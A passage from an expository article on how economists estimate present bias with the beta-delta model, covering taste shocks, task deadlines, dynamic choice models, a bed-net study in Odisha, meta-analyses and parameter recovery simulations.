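Given the chance, the person would plan to take the 50 on impatient days and wait on patient ones, and would stick to this plan, so they aren't in conflict with their future self. The reversal appears because the experimenter makes them choose the same option for both kinds of day.

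Someone using the beta-delta model would infer that the person has a delta of 0.525 and a beta that changes from day to day, either 0.76 (0.4/0.525) or 1.71 (0.9/0.525). A person with correct expectations should sometimes turn out to be more patient than they planned, which suggests a way to test the explanation. In Halevy's experiments, many of the students who changed their minds were more patient than they had planned.

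Random patience also undermines the method of pricing out choices. Suppose a person with these discount factors does a fixed amount of work and is paid for it later. On the day of the work, they ask for 1/0.4 or 1/0.9 times the cost of the work, an average of 2.15 times. In advance, they ask for 1/0.525, or 1.90, times the cost. The experimenter would calculate a beta of 1.90/2.15, or 0.88, even though the person is time-consistent. Making the payment more distant wouldn't help, because today's discount factor applies to the whole future. The condition that an extra dollar must be worth the same in every state rules this case out, but making the sums small and the delay long isn't enough to check that the condition holds.

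If the person overestimates how often they will be patient, the model moves closer to the standard one. In the extreme case, someone who is certain they will be patient in future but is always impatient behaves exactly like a fully naive person with present bias. The difference matters for policy. In the credit market that Chatterjee and Garrett study, borrowers with correct expectations still pay a penalty when they spend early, but a regulator who knows no more than the lenders can't make them better off.

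### How much the usual interpretation still explains

The theorem is not evidence that people are time-consistent. In the 2021 version of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky also prove that whenever a person's later ranking sometimes differs from their advance ranking, time-inconsistent preferences can explain the choices too. When people face surprises, ruling out time inconsistency is therefore at least as hard as ruling out time consistency.

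The best reason to keep believing in present bias is that systematic reversals usually go towards the more immediately gratifying option. Strack and Taubinsky think this is unlikely to be a coincidence or to arise only because researchers don't publish other results. Taste shocks can explain any one of these experiments, but each explanation requires a different assumption. For snacks, the rare craving for fruit has to be much stronger than the usual craving for chocolate. For work, people have to learn more about the later week than about the earlier one. If most of the news instead concerns the week that has just begun, as would be more natural to expect, the usual method underestimates present bias.

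## Estimates from behaviour outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see only what people ended up doing. They may know when someone paid a parking fine, but not when that person had planned to pay it or how busy they were in the meantime. Without an advance choice to compare with the later one, any estimate of beta depends on how behaviour changes over time and on assumptions about unmeasured costs and benefits.

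### Finishing a task before a deadline

People often finish tasks at the last minute, and some researchers have treated this as a sign of present bias. One study classified people as procrastinators if they chose their health plan close to the deadline. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) asked what completion dates alone can reveal about beta, delta and beta-hat.

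In their model, a person can do a task once, on any day up to a deadline, and may face a penalty for missing it. Each day they learn that day's cost of doing the task. Costs are drawn independently each day from the same distribution, which the person knows and the researcher doesn't. The researcher knows the exact probability that the person will do the task on each day if they haven't already done it. No real dataset gives these probabilities exactly, so the researcher's job is easier in the model than in practice.

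The person does the task if it costs less today than waiting seems to cost. Call the apparent cost of waiting on day t wₜ. For a sophisticated person,

wₜ = βδpₜ₊₁cₜ₊₁ + δ(1 − pₜ₊₁)wₜ₊₁,

where pₜ₊₁ is the chance that they will do the task tomorrow and cₜ₊₁ is its average cost if they do. The last term has no separate beta because wₜ₊₁ already includes one.

Suppose a person has three days to file a form, and each day filing is equally likely to cost 10, 30 or 60. Beta and delta are both 1. If the person has not filed by day 3, they must file then whatever the cost, which is 33.3 on average. On day 2 they therefore file if the cost is 10 or 30. On day 1 the expected cost of waiting is only 24.4, because they have two more chances of a low cost, so they file only if the cost is 10. The chance that they file, if they have not already done so, rises from one third on day 1 to two thirds on day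 2 and 1 on day 3, even though they have no present bias.

Heidhues and Strack prove that a person who has not yet completed a task never becomes less likely to complete it on a given day as the deadline approaches, whatever the values of beta, delta and beta-hat. With fewer days left, the person has fewer chances of a lower cost, so they accept a higher one. The result applies to one person or to a group of identical people. In a mixed group, the completion rate among those who remain can fall for a while, because the people most likely to complete the task tend to do so first.

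### Why any beta and delta fit

Now suppose that someone else has a beta of 0.7 and that a bad day costs them 120 instead of 60.

| | Beta of 1 | Beta of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on a good, ordinary and bad day | 10, 30, 60 | 10, 30, 120 |
| Apparent cost of waiting on day 1 | 24.4 | 21.8 |
| Apparent cost of waiting on day 2 | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| Chance of filing on days 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 |

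The second person cares less about future costs but has more to fear from a bad day at the end. These differences offset each other, so both people file at the same rates. In this example, it doesn't matter whether the second person is naive or sophisticated, because on day 1 both types expect to file on day 2 unless it is a bad day.

The researcher doesn't know the costs. The filing dates would be informative if the researcher knew that a bad day cost 60. At that cost, someone with a beta of 0.7 would wait on an ordinary day 2, because waiting would seem to cost only 23.3.

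Heidhues and Strack prove that this problem is general. If completion rates never fall towards the deadline, then for any beta and delta up to 1, some distribution of costs and benefits would lead a sophisticated person to produce exactly those rates. The same holds for a fully naive person as long as delta is below 1 and missing the deadline carries a penalty. The proofs don't cover partially naive people, but this is little help to a researcher who can't rule out the other two types. Knowing delta doesn't solve the problem. Even knowing the average and variance of the costs wouldn't rule out a beta and delta of 1, unless the researcher also knew the penalty.

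Researchers who estimate beta from completion dates get an answer by assuming a shape for the distribution of the task's net benefit. Heidhues and Strack show how much this assumption matters by simulating a person who has five days to do a task and whose beta and delta are both 1. The net benefit is uniformly distributed, meaning every value within a range is equally likely. The researcher knows delta and the mean and standard deviation of the net benefit, but has to guess the distribution's shape.

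| Assumed distribution | Beta if the researcher assumes naivety | Beta if the researcher assumes sophistication |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

A researcher who tried only the four wrong shapes and kept the best fit would conclude that the person was naive with a beta of 0.82. The fit is so close that the researcher could not detect the mistake from a real dataset. More days of data don't solve the problem. In a variation where the person is naive with a true beta of 0.9, the estimates move further from 0.9 as the number of days grows.

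Even knowing the right family of cost distributions may not be enough to estimate beta. In another of their examples, two drivers each have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One has a beta of 1, and the other is sophisticated and has a beta of 0.8. Both draw their costs from log-normal distributions, but with different parameters. Both have about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't paid yet, and their chances differ by less than half a percentage point on every other day.

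### Asking what waiting is worth

A researcher could learn more by asking people each day how much they would pay to be rid of the task. Someone waiting for a better day should find delay much less attractive as the days run out. A present-biased person may put off even a task that is almost equally burdensome every day.

Suppose the researcher learns that waiting seems to cost the first person in the table 24.4 on day 1 and 33.3 on day 2. If delta is 1 and the person is sophisticated, the formula for day 1 gives

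24.4 = β × ⅔ × c + ⅓ × 33.3,

so β × c = 20, where c is the average cost on the days when the person would file on day 2. The filing rates limit c. The person files on day 1 a third of the time, so the cheapest third of days must cost less than 24.4. The next third must cost between 24.4 and 33.3. If costs can't be negative, c is between 12.2 and 28.9, and beta is therefore between 0.69 and 1.64.

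This narrows the estimate but still allows both strong present bias and strong future bias. In Heidhues and Strack's five-day example, the corresponding range for beta is 0.82 to 1.28. With 20 days, the range is narrow only if the researcher knows that delta is 1. Otherwise, a beta of 0.84 still fits. The method also assumes that money is worth the same to the person every day.

### Paying to make one's own options worse

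In Heidhues and Strack's model, even a sophisticated person, who foresees their own procrastination, never wants an earlier deadline, because an extra day is one more chance to find a convenient time for the task. The 2019 version, *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, applies this to students who set themselves early deadlines. Either the beta-delta model doesn't describe these students, or they expect some days to be systematically worse than others.

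A person who knows they are present-biased may want to penalise their own future choices. Suppose someone has a voucher for a restaurant meal, which they must use tomorrow or the day after. On each day the menu is equally likely to be worth 40 or 100 to them. Their beta is 0.5 and their delta is 1. If tomorrow's menu is worth 40, they will eat at once, because the next day's menu is worth 70 on average and waiting for it will feel worth only 35. They will also eat at once if tomorrow's menu is worth 100, so their expected enjoyment is 70.

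Now add an unpleasant fee, equivalent to 12 units of utility, that they must pay whenever they use the voucher. If tomorrow's menu is worth 40, eating at once will give them 28, while waiting will feel like half of 58, or 29. They will wait, and their expected enjoyment, after the fee, rises to

½ × (100 − 12) + ½ × (70 − 12) = 73.

A sophisticated person would accept the fee even without compensation. A naive person with the same beta expects to wait for a better menu even without the fee. They predict an enjoyment of 85 without the fee and 73 with it, so they refuse. Someone with a beta of 1 refuses for the same reason. Within the beta-delta model, accepting the fee therefore shows that the person expects to be present-biased, but not how strongly.

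A refusal is harder to interpret. Heidhues and Strack note that when a task starts to bring benefits on the day it is finished, a present-biased person may want an earlier deadline, but existing calculations suggest that such a person would pay little for it.

### Choices that change the future

Outside the laboratory, people make many choices repeatedly, and each one affects what happens later. A household that buys one brand of margarine may get used to it, and a woman who skips a cancer screening this year may face a higher risk next year. Economists analyse such behaviour with dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a person picks one of a few options each period, based on each option's utility today, its effect on the future and a random shock that the researcher doesn't see.

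Dynamic discrete choice models also involve costs that researchers don't observe. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, shows that any pair of beta and delta can fit the choices perfectly if the utilities are free to vary. For example, a household may skip a purchase because it doesn't care about next week or because it doesn't much like the product, and researchers can't tell which from the choice alone.

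Researchers try to separate these explanations with an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that some variable affects what a person can expect in the future but not the utility of a given option today. In the margarine example, the variable is the price of a rival brand, B. Suppose a household is deciding whether to buy brand A or a different kind of spread. Today's price of B doesn't change what A costs or how it tastes. But it helps predict B's price next week, and a household that gets used to A will benefit less if B is cheap then. So if B's price affects whether the household buys A today, the household must care about next week. The restriction would fail if a low price for B made A feel overpriced.

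### Why the product is easier to estimate than beta or delta

Abbring and colleagues show how two exclusion restrictions can identify both parameters when there are three periods. In period 2 only one period is left, so the person's response to the excluded variable depends on the product βδ. If R₂ is the size of that response and A is the effect of the variable on expected utility in period 3, then

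R₂ = βδA.

The researcher can calculate A from the data, so this equation gives βδ. In period 1 the person also has to consider how they will trade off periods 2 and 3. They would like their future self to use δ for that trade-off, but know that it will use βδ. The response in period 1 is

R₁ = βδB + (βδ)²C + βδ × δD,

where B, C and D are again numbers that the researcher can calculate. Since βδ is already known, the only unknown is the δ in the last term.

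The researcher can separate beta from delta only through that term, which may be small. Suppose beta is 0.8 and delta is 0.5, so βδ is 0.4, and B is 1, C is 0.1 and D is 0.2. Then R₁ is 0.456. A researcher who measures it as 0.465, an error of 2%, will estimate a delta of 0.61 and a beta of 0.65.

With more periods, the equations become longer polynomials in beta and delta and can have several solutions. When the choices have no final period and the person can be in n situations, two restrictions can leave up to n² solutions. The margarine model has 120 situations, each a combination of prices and brand loyalty, so the limit is 14,400 pairs of beta and delta. The model has about 3,400 usable restrictions, which should rule out most of these pairs.

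Imprecision is the more serious problem. Abbring and colleagues simulated the three-period choices of a million people with a beta of 0.80 and a delta of 0.50. With the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both values. With ordinary sampling error, the estimates from 100 simulated datasets were scattered along the curve βδ = 0.40, the same kind of curve that a single indifference point produces. When they fitted the exponential model instead, which fixes beta at 1, they got a precise but wrong estimate of 0.40 for delta.

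Abbring and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the fact that exclusion restrictions measure how strongly people respond to the future, and a low beta and a low delta both weaken that response. In an experiment, a person can show present bias directly by choosing differently when a reward becomes immediate, but an exclusion restriction gives only indirect evidence of a reversal. The researcher finds the delta that would explain one response if beta were 1, then checks whether it also explains the other. If it doesn't, the reason may be a beta below 1 or a mistaken assumption about utility.

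The method also requires people to be sophisticated, because the researcher can't see what people in period 1 expect to do in period 2 and uses what they actually do instead.

Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, developed a model that allows for partial naivety. They used it to study why many women don't have mammograms, and an earlier version of the paper (Fang and Wang, 2010) reported evidence of both present bias and naivety. Abbring and Daljord later showed that the main proof that the data could identify the parameters was incorrect and incomplete. The estimates could still be right, and Abbring and colleagues think that the model may still be identified. But without a valid proof, other parameter values might explain the same decisions equally well.

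### Bed nets in Odisha

Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, collected data to provide an exclusion restriction. They worked with a micro-lender that offered its clients insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Odisha, an Indian state with a lot of malaria. The nets needed retreatment after six and twelve months. The analysis covers 566 households.

Households could buy a net on credit under either of two contracts. The standard contract cost 173 rupees for a single net, and each of the two later treatments cost 15 rupees in cash. The commitment contract cost 203 rupees and included both treatments. A day's farm work paid about 50 rupees.

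About half of the households bought a net, and the buyers divided almost equally between the contracts. After six months, households re-treated 92% of the nets sold with prepaid treatments but only 36% of the others. After twelve months, the figures were 84% and 19%.

Before the sale, interviewers asked people how likely they thought an adult was to catch malaria in the next year with no net, with an untreated net and with a treated one. People answered by holding up between zero and ten fingers. These beliefs are the excluded variable. Someone who thinks nets work well expects to gain more from buying one, but Mahajan and colleagues assume that the belief doesn't change how a household feels today. If households with more faith in nets are hardly more likely to buy them, the model implies that households give the future little weight.

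The interviewers also asked people to choose between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. About a quarter showed at least one static reversal in the direction associated with present bias. Mahajan and colleagues used these reversals as an imperfect signal of whether someone was time-consistent, naive or sophisticated. They estimated the share of households of each type without assigning any particular household to a type.

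### Which types the data can identify

Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, three periods of choices point-identify beta and delta for sophisticated people, and delta for time-consistent people. A sophisticated person correctly predicts their later choices, so the researcher can use the observed choices in place of the person's expectations. A naive person bases their first decision on later choices they wrongly expect to make, so the researcher never observes those choices. For naive people, the data still identify the product of beta and delta, but give only a range for each parameter. The same is true of partially naive people, whose beta-hat is also unknown.

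For the bed nets, Mahajan and colleagues get a single value for naive people by assuming that every type has the same delta. They leave out partial naivety.

They estimate that 36% of households are time-consistent, while 48% are time-inconsistent and naive and 16% are time-inconsistent and sophisticated. Delta is almost exactly 1 over six months. Beta is 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones, far below the 0.8 to 0.9 common in experiments that use work tasks.

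If people's beliefs about nets are right, these values imply that present bias costs the median household 812 rupees in extra malaria expenses over the study, about four times the price of a net. But a naive household deciding whether to buy a net treats a future loss of 812 rupees as if it were only 47.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The three shares come from a formula borrowed from genetics. For a number ψ between 0 and 1, the time-consistent share is ψ², the naive share is 2ψ(1 − ψ) and the sophisticated share is (1 − ψ)². A ψ of 0.6 gives 36%, 48% and 16%. Once the time-consistent share is estimated at 36%, the formula fixes the other two. It also limits the naive share to at most 50%, whatever the data. The finding that naive households outnumber sophisticated ones by three to one is therefore much less secure than the narrow confidence intervals suggest.

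Reversals in the survey answers are also a weak signal of type. Every payment in the questions was at least a month away, so in the beta-delta model beta should have cancelled out unless the present lasts longer than a month. The estimated shares of each type are nearly the same for people who showed a reversal, 35% of whom are time-consistent, and people who didn't, 36% of whom are. The method requires the signal to shift these shares, but the shift is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates probably depend heavily on the assumed functional forms.

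Mahajan and colleagues also fitted other versions of the model.

| Version | Delta over six months | Beta, naive | Beta, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Same beta for both types | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Separate delta for time-consistent households | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| No household characteristics | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Survey answers and contract choice reveal type exactly | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
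| Everyone time-consistent | 0.01 | – | – |

In all of these versions, at least some households give the future very little weight, which explains why so many turned down a cheap product that they believed in. This low weight comes from beta in the first three versions and entirely from delta in the last two. A delta of 0.01 over six months is hard to believe, which is a good reason to prefer the versions with present bias. Mahajan and colleagues also report fitting the three-type model to a simulated population of only time-consistent people. They didn't get the pattern they found in Odisha, where beta is tiny and delta is close to 1. But the third version reverses the order of the two betas, so the data don't show whether naive or sophisticated households are more biased.

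Very low betas could also have causes that the model leaves out. The model treats a rupee as equally valuable in good and bad months, so a household with no cash on the day of the re-treatment looks present-biased. It also assumes that people's stated beliefs are their real ones. About three-quarters said that someone without a net would certainly get malaria. If some of them were exaggerating or being polite, they had less reason to buy a net than the model assumes, and their true beta was higher than the estimate.

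Abbring and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to restrict their future choices might be more promising evidence than exclusion restrictions alone. The commitment contract let households restrict their choices in this way, but it did little to identify the sophisticated ones. By the model's estimates, sophisticated households made up about 9% of commitment contract buyers and 8% of standard contract buyers, and naive households were slightly more likely than sophisticated ones to choose commitment.

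### What each kind of data requires

Heidhues and Strack's result seems to conflict with work that is more optimistic about identifying beta and delta from similar decisions. Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, study decisions in which a person can stop for good, for example by dropping out of school. If the utility of each option stays the same over time, any change in behaviour as the end approaches must come from changes in the future the person faces, so time acts as the excluded variable. Wang and colleagues prove that four consecutive periods are enough to identify beta and delta for a sophisticated person, and the final three periods for a naive one.

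A task with a deadline is also a choice that a person can end for good, and Heidhues and Strack assume that its costs and benefits follow the same distribution every day. The results differ mainly because Wang and colleagues assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the random shocks. Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, makes the same assumption and identifies both parameters for a sophisticated person without requiring a choice that the person can end for good. Both papers report that their estimators work well in simulations. But the five-day example shows that assuming the wrong distribution for the shocks can give an estimated beta of 0.82 when the true value is 1, without visibly worsening the fit.

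In a revision design, delta cancels out because the same person makes the same choice twice. None of the field methods has this advantage, so each needs other assumptions to separate beta from delta.

| Data | Main assumptions | What the researcher can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Completion dates | Costs and benefits follow the same unknown distribution every day | Nothing about beta or delta if people may be sophisticated or fully naive |
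| Completion dates and the value of waiting | The same, plus sophistication and a stable value of money | A range for beta, which is narrow only with many days and a known delta |
| Repeated choices with an excluded variable | Known distribution of shocks, sophistication and a valid exclusion restriction | The product of beta and delta, and imprecise values for each |
| Repeated choices that a person can end for good | Known distribution of shocks and stable utility | Beta and delta, if people are all sophisticated or all naive |
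| Bed-net purchases, stated beliefs and survey choices | Known distribution of shocks, beliefs that don't affect current utility, a common delta, no partial naivety and a formula for the shares | Beta for each type and the share of each type |

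## Pooled estimates and simulation tests of the methods

Individual studies have estimated beta at anywhere from below 0.1 to above 1.5. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so its average depends less on any one sample or design. But if the methods are flawed, combining more results won't correct the errors they cause. Researchers can partly check a method by applying it to simulated people whose beta they already know.

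### The average beta for money and for other rewards

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies of beta and delta. For money, the average beta is 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting, in which researchers are more likely to report some results than others. For other rewards, the average is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no evidence of selective reporting. People show the least present bias over money, more over work, and the most over rewards they consume.

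The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between money and other rewards is probably not due to chance. The Berkeley experiment had found such a difference between work and money, but only in one group of students.

In an earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), Cheung and colleagues report searching for published papers, working papers and theses, and narrowing 2,351 candidates to 62 papers with 81 estimates. A paper had to give an estimate of beta and enough information to calculate its standard error. Another 42 papers had suitable data but no estimate. Cheung and colleagues asked the papers' authors for the data or an estimate, but only three sent data.

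Averaging the estimates requires deciding how much weight to give each study. Suppose one study estimates a beta of 0.99 with a standard error of 0.005, and another estimates 0.85 with a standard error of 0.05. If both measure the same true beta, the first should get 100 times as much weight, and the average is 0.99. But if the true beta varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a study with no sampling error measures beta in only one setting. The weights are then nearly equal, and the average is 0.93.

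The 2021 version used the second approach, a random-effects model, and found that almost all the variation between estimates for money came from real differences between studies. About 57% of the estimates were significantly below 1, 36% did not differ significantly from 1, and 7% showed future bias. An interval such as 0.905 to 0.972 therefore shows how uncertain the average is, and the next study's estimate could easily fall outside it.

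### Correcting for missing results

Suppose researchers report a beta below 1 even when it is imprecise, but tend to leave out imprecise estimates above 1 because they look like mistakes. Precise estimates will be close to the truth either way, but the imprecise ones that researchers report will be too low on average. To look for this pattern, researchers can fit a line to the estimates:

estimated beta = α₀ + α₁ × standard error.

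In the 2021 data for money, the slope α₁ was −1.57, so an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 tended to be about 0.16 lower than a perfectly precise one. For other rewards, the slope was close to zero, but there were only 13 estimates, too few to rule out selective reporting.

Cheung and colleagues then used trim-and-fill, which removes the estimates that make the pattern lopsided, finds the centre of the rest, then puts the removed estimates back along with imaginary counterparts on the other side. This raised the average beta for money from 0.82 to 0.87. The 2025 average of 0.938, based on more studies, implies about half as much present bias as 0.87 does.

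A newer and larger meta-analysis puts beta even closer to 1. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, collected 1,050 estimates from 130 studies of money and other rewards. The simple average of the estimates was 0.919, and corrections for selective reporting raised it to between 0.95 and 0.99.

These corrections assume that without selective reporting, imprecise studies would get the same results on average as precise ones, which isn't always true. The thesis found that estimates based on the point where people switch between two payments had the opposite pattern, probably because of how researchers calculate them.

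Corrections can also fail to remove the bias. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes how Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses with large replications on 15 topics in psychology. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were nearly three times as large as those in the replications, and three standard corrections hardly reduced the gap. Meta-analyses of present bias could have the same problem, although economics experiments have replicated somewhat better than psychology experiments.

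### Dividing a budget between two dates

One meta-analysis covers only experiments that use the convex time budget, the method of the Nairobi and Berkeley experiments. In the version with money, people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, and the experimenter varies the dates and the return on waiting. If utility follows a power function, a person who obeys the beta-delta formula chooses

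later payment / earlier payment = [βδᵏ(1 + r)]^σ.

Here k is the number of days between the payments, and each dollar the person gives up on the earlier date adds 1 + r dollars to the later payment. Beta appears only if the earlier payment is immediate. The number σ measures how strongly the person responds to the return and is larger when utility is closer to linear.

Suppose someone can have $20 on the later date or move some of it to the earlier date, and makes these three choices:

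| Earlier date | Later dollars per earlier dollar | Earlier payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the future | 1.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| In the future | 1.25 | $7.11 | $11.11 |
| Today | 1.25 | $8.89 | $8.89 |

The equal split in the first row means that delta is 1. In the second row, the later payment is 1.5625 times the earlier one. Since 1.5625 is 1.25 squared, σ is 2, which corresponds to square-root utility. In the last row the payments are equal again, so 1.25 × beta must be 1, and beta is 0.8.

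Choices between single payments can't separate beta from the shape of utility in this way. The convex time budget works less well for people who put everything on one date, since their choices show only that the return was high or low enough for them to do so.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019; journal version 2021) pools 220 estimates of beta from 28 articles. About 77% of them are below 1. The table shows the averages for money and for work under different methods, after Imai and colleagues removed three unusually influential estimates.

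| Method | Money | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by precision, no correction | 0.994 | 0.907 |
| Let beta differ between studies, no correction | 0.976 | 0.880 |
| Extend the fitted line to a standard error of zero | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Model how likely researchers are to publish each result | 0.987 | 0.904 |
| Use mainly the most precise estimates | 0.991 | 0.927 |

For money, every method gives an average within 0.03 of 1. For work, four of the five give a beta of roughly 0.9, but extending the fitted line removes nearly all the present bias. Imai and colleagues conclude that beta for work is between 0.90 and 0.93 after correction. This result is less certain than the one for money because it rests on only 24 estimates from nine studies. The thesis also found signs of selective reporting in studies of work, so the uncorrected 0.750 for all non-monetary rewards warrants some caution.

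The 2021 version by Cheung and colleagues also found an average of 0.98 in studies that used convex time budgets, higher than in studies that used lists of choices between two payments. The method may not be the cause of this difference, which was no longer significant once they accounted for other features of the studies, such as who took part and how they were paid.

### What else differs between studies

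Cheung and colleagues found more present bias in the general population than among university students. They suggest that students who sign up for an experiment and arrive on time may have unusually good self-control. Whether the rewards were real or hypothetical made no significant difference.

Imai and colleagues found a lower beta when people received the "immediate" money by the end of the session instead of later that day, which fits the Nairobi result. But the thesis found a lower beta when the "immediate" reward arrived on a different day. If the present lasts only a few hours, that delay should have raised beta towards 1.

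Comparisons like these can be misleading because the designs were not randomly assigned to studies. A study that pays a day late may also have less educated participants or a less trusted experimenter. The Nairobi experiment avoided most of this problem by varying the payment time within a single study.

The evidence is also mixed on whether allowing for non-linear utility raises estimates of beta. The thesis found higher betas in studies that allowed for it, as the theory predicts when utility is concave. In 2021, Cheung and colleagues found the same in a simple comparison, but not after they accounted for other differences between studies.

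### Errors that the studies share

Pooling reduces random error because errors in different directions cancel out. If all the studies share the same error, pooling makes the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose 100 studies each have a standard error of 0.05, and a flaw in their common method lowers every estimate by 0.05. The average has a standard error of only 0.005, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 0.01 on either side of a value that is about 0.05 too low. Correcting for selective reporting won't help, because the flaw affects precise and imprecise studies equally.

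Experiments on present bias share several features that could cause such errors. Many pay participants for one randomly drawn choice, and Reddinger found far more present bias when people knew that their choice would count. In revision experiments, people can also learn new information between their first and second choices, and we can't tell how much of the change this information caused by pooling more experiments.

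The difference between the pooled estimates of beta for money and for other rewards could partly come from an error shared by the money studies. People can spend money later than they receive it, which can push estimates of beta towards 1 only in those studies. The difference therefore doesn't show that people feel less present bias about what they buy with the money.

Cheung and colleagues also warn in the 2021 version that their analysis does not test the beta-delta formula against other models such as hyperbolic discounting, but they see it as evidence that people's preferences are inconsistent over time. For estimates from choices made on a single day, this conclusion depends on assuming time invariance, which many of the students in Halevy's experiments violated.

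### Testing the method on simulated people

A parameter recovery simulation tests whether an estimation method produces accurate estimates when the model is true. The researcher simulates people with known values of beta and delta, has them answer the experiment's questions with some random error, and estimates beta and delta from their answers. If the estimates are far from the known values, the method is unreliable even under ideal conditions.

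Inukai, Shimodaira and Shiozawa (2024), in *Investigation of the convex time budget experiment by parameter recovery simulation*, tested the convex time budget on simulated people. Each simulated person answered 42 questions about payments 70 days apart. The earlier payment was immediate in half of the questions and came a day later in the other half. Each half used 21 rates of return, with 1 + r ranging from 0.6 to 2. The 700 types of simulated person combined ten values of beta from 0.85 to 1.12, ten values of delta and seven shapes of utility.

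They also added random error to each choice, with a standard deviation between 1 and 20 percentage points of the largest possible early payment. This range is realistic, since the typical gap between a person's choices and the fitted model was 14 points for the median participant in data from Andreoni and Sprenger's original experiment.

When the error was 5 points, the method detected a beta of 0.97 only about half the time. It detected present bias in 90% of cases only when the true beta was below 0.91. When the error was 10 points or more, the method missed even a beta of 0.85 in more than 10% of cases. By contrast, it detected a daily delta below 0.9962 more than 90% of the time at every level of error.

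Delta is easier to detect because it applies to each of the 70 days. Lowering the daily delta from 1 to 0.9987 reduces the weight on the later payment by 9%, while lowering beta from 1 to 0.97 reduces it by only 3%. In the 2023 working-paper version, Inukai and colleagues show that the estimates scatter along a curve on which βδ⁷⁰ is constant. The questions without an immediate payment should in principle separate beta from delta, but small random errors are enough to make the two hard to distinguish.

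Most questions also provide little information about a small bias. One simulated type has a delta of 1 and utility that is fairly close to linear. Under the simulation's formulas, lowering this type's beta from 1 to 0.97 changes the early payment by at most about 11 points, and by more than two points in only six of the 21 questions with an immediate payment. In the other 15, the return on waiting is so high or so low that the person puts nearly everything on one date with either beta.

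Adding questions made the estimates more precise, but changing only the delays or rates did not help much. Real participants would get tired of a much longer experiment, so Inukai and colleagues recommend against combining convex time budgets with the beta-delta model to study present bias. This advice seems too broad for work and food, where beta may be well below the values they simulated, but it is more convincing for money, where the pooled estimates are close to 1.

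Low precision also makes selective reporting more harmful. If the true beta is 0.97 and the standard error is 0.05, an estimate is significantly below 1 only if it is about 0.90 or lower. A journal that published only significant estimates of present bias would report a bias at least three times its true size.

### Estimates for individuals and for groups

These errors matter most when researchers estimate beta for each person. When the random error in choices was 20 points, Inukai and colleagues could not reliably tell two people apart unless their betas differed by at least 0.1.

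Researchers often use individual estimates to count how many people are present-biased, and imprecise estimates can greatly inflate this count. Suppose everyone in a group has a beta of 1, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 46% of the group will have an estimate below 0.99, the cut-off for present bias in the Berkeley experiment. The errors also make people look more different from one another than they are. If the true betas instead had a standard deviation of 0.05, only a fifth of the variance in the estimates would come from real differences between people. Two measurements of the same people's betas would then have a correlation of about 0.2, even if nobody's beta had changed.

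Group estimates are much more precise than individual ones because random errors largely cancel out. If each person's estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the average for 100 people has a standard error of about 0.01. The simulations therefore don't invalidate the meta-analysis of convex time budgets, in which Imai and colleagues pooled only group estimates. They found only 44 summaries of individual estimates, from ten studies.

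But averaging doesn't remove every error. In the simulations, noisy choices also pulled the typical estimate of beta towards 1, so the average of many such estimates would still be too close to 1. A group estimate gives little information about any particular member.
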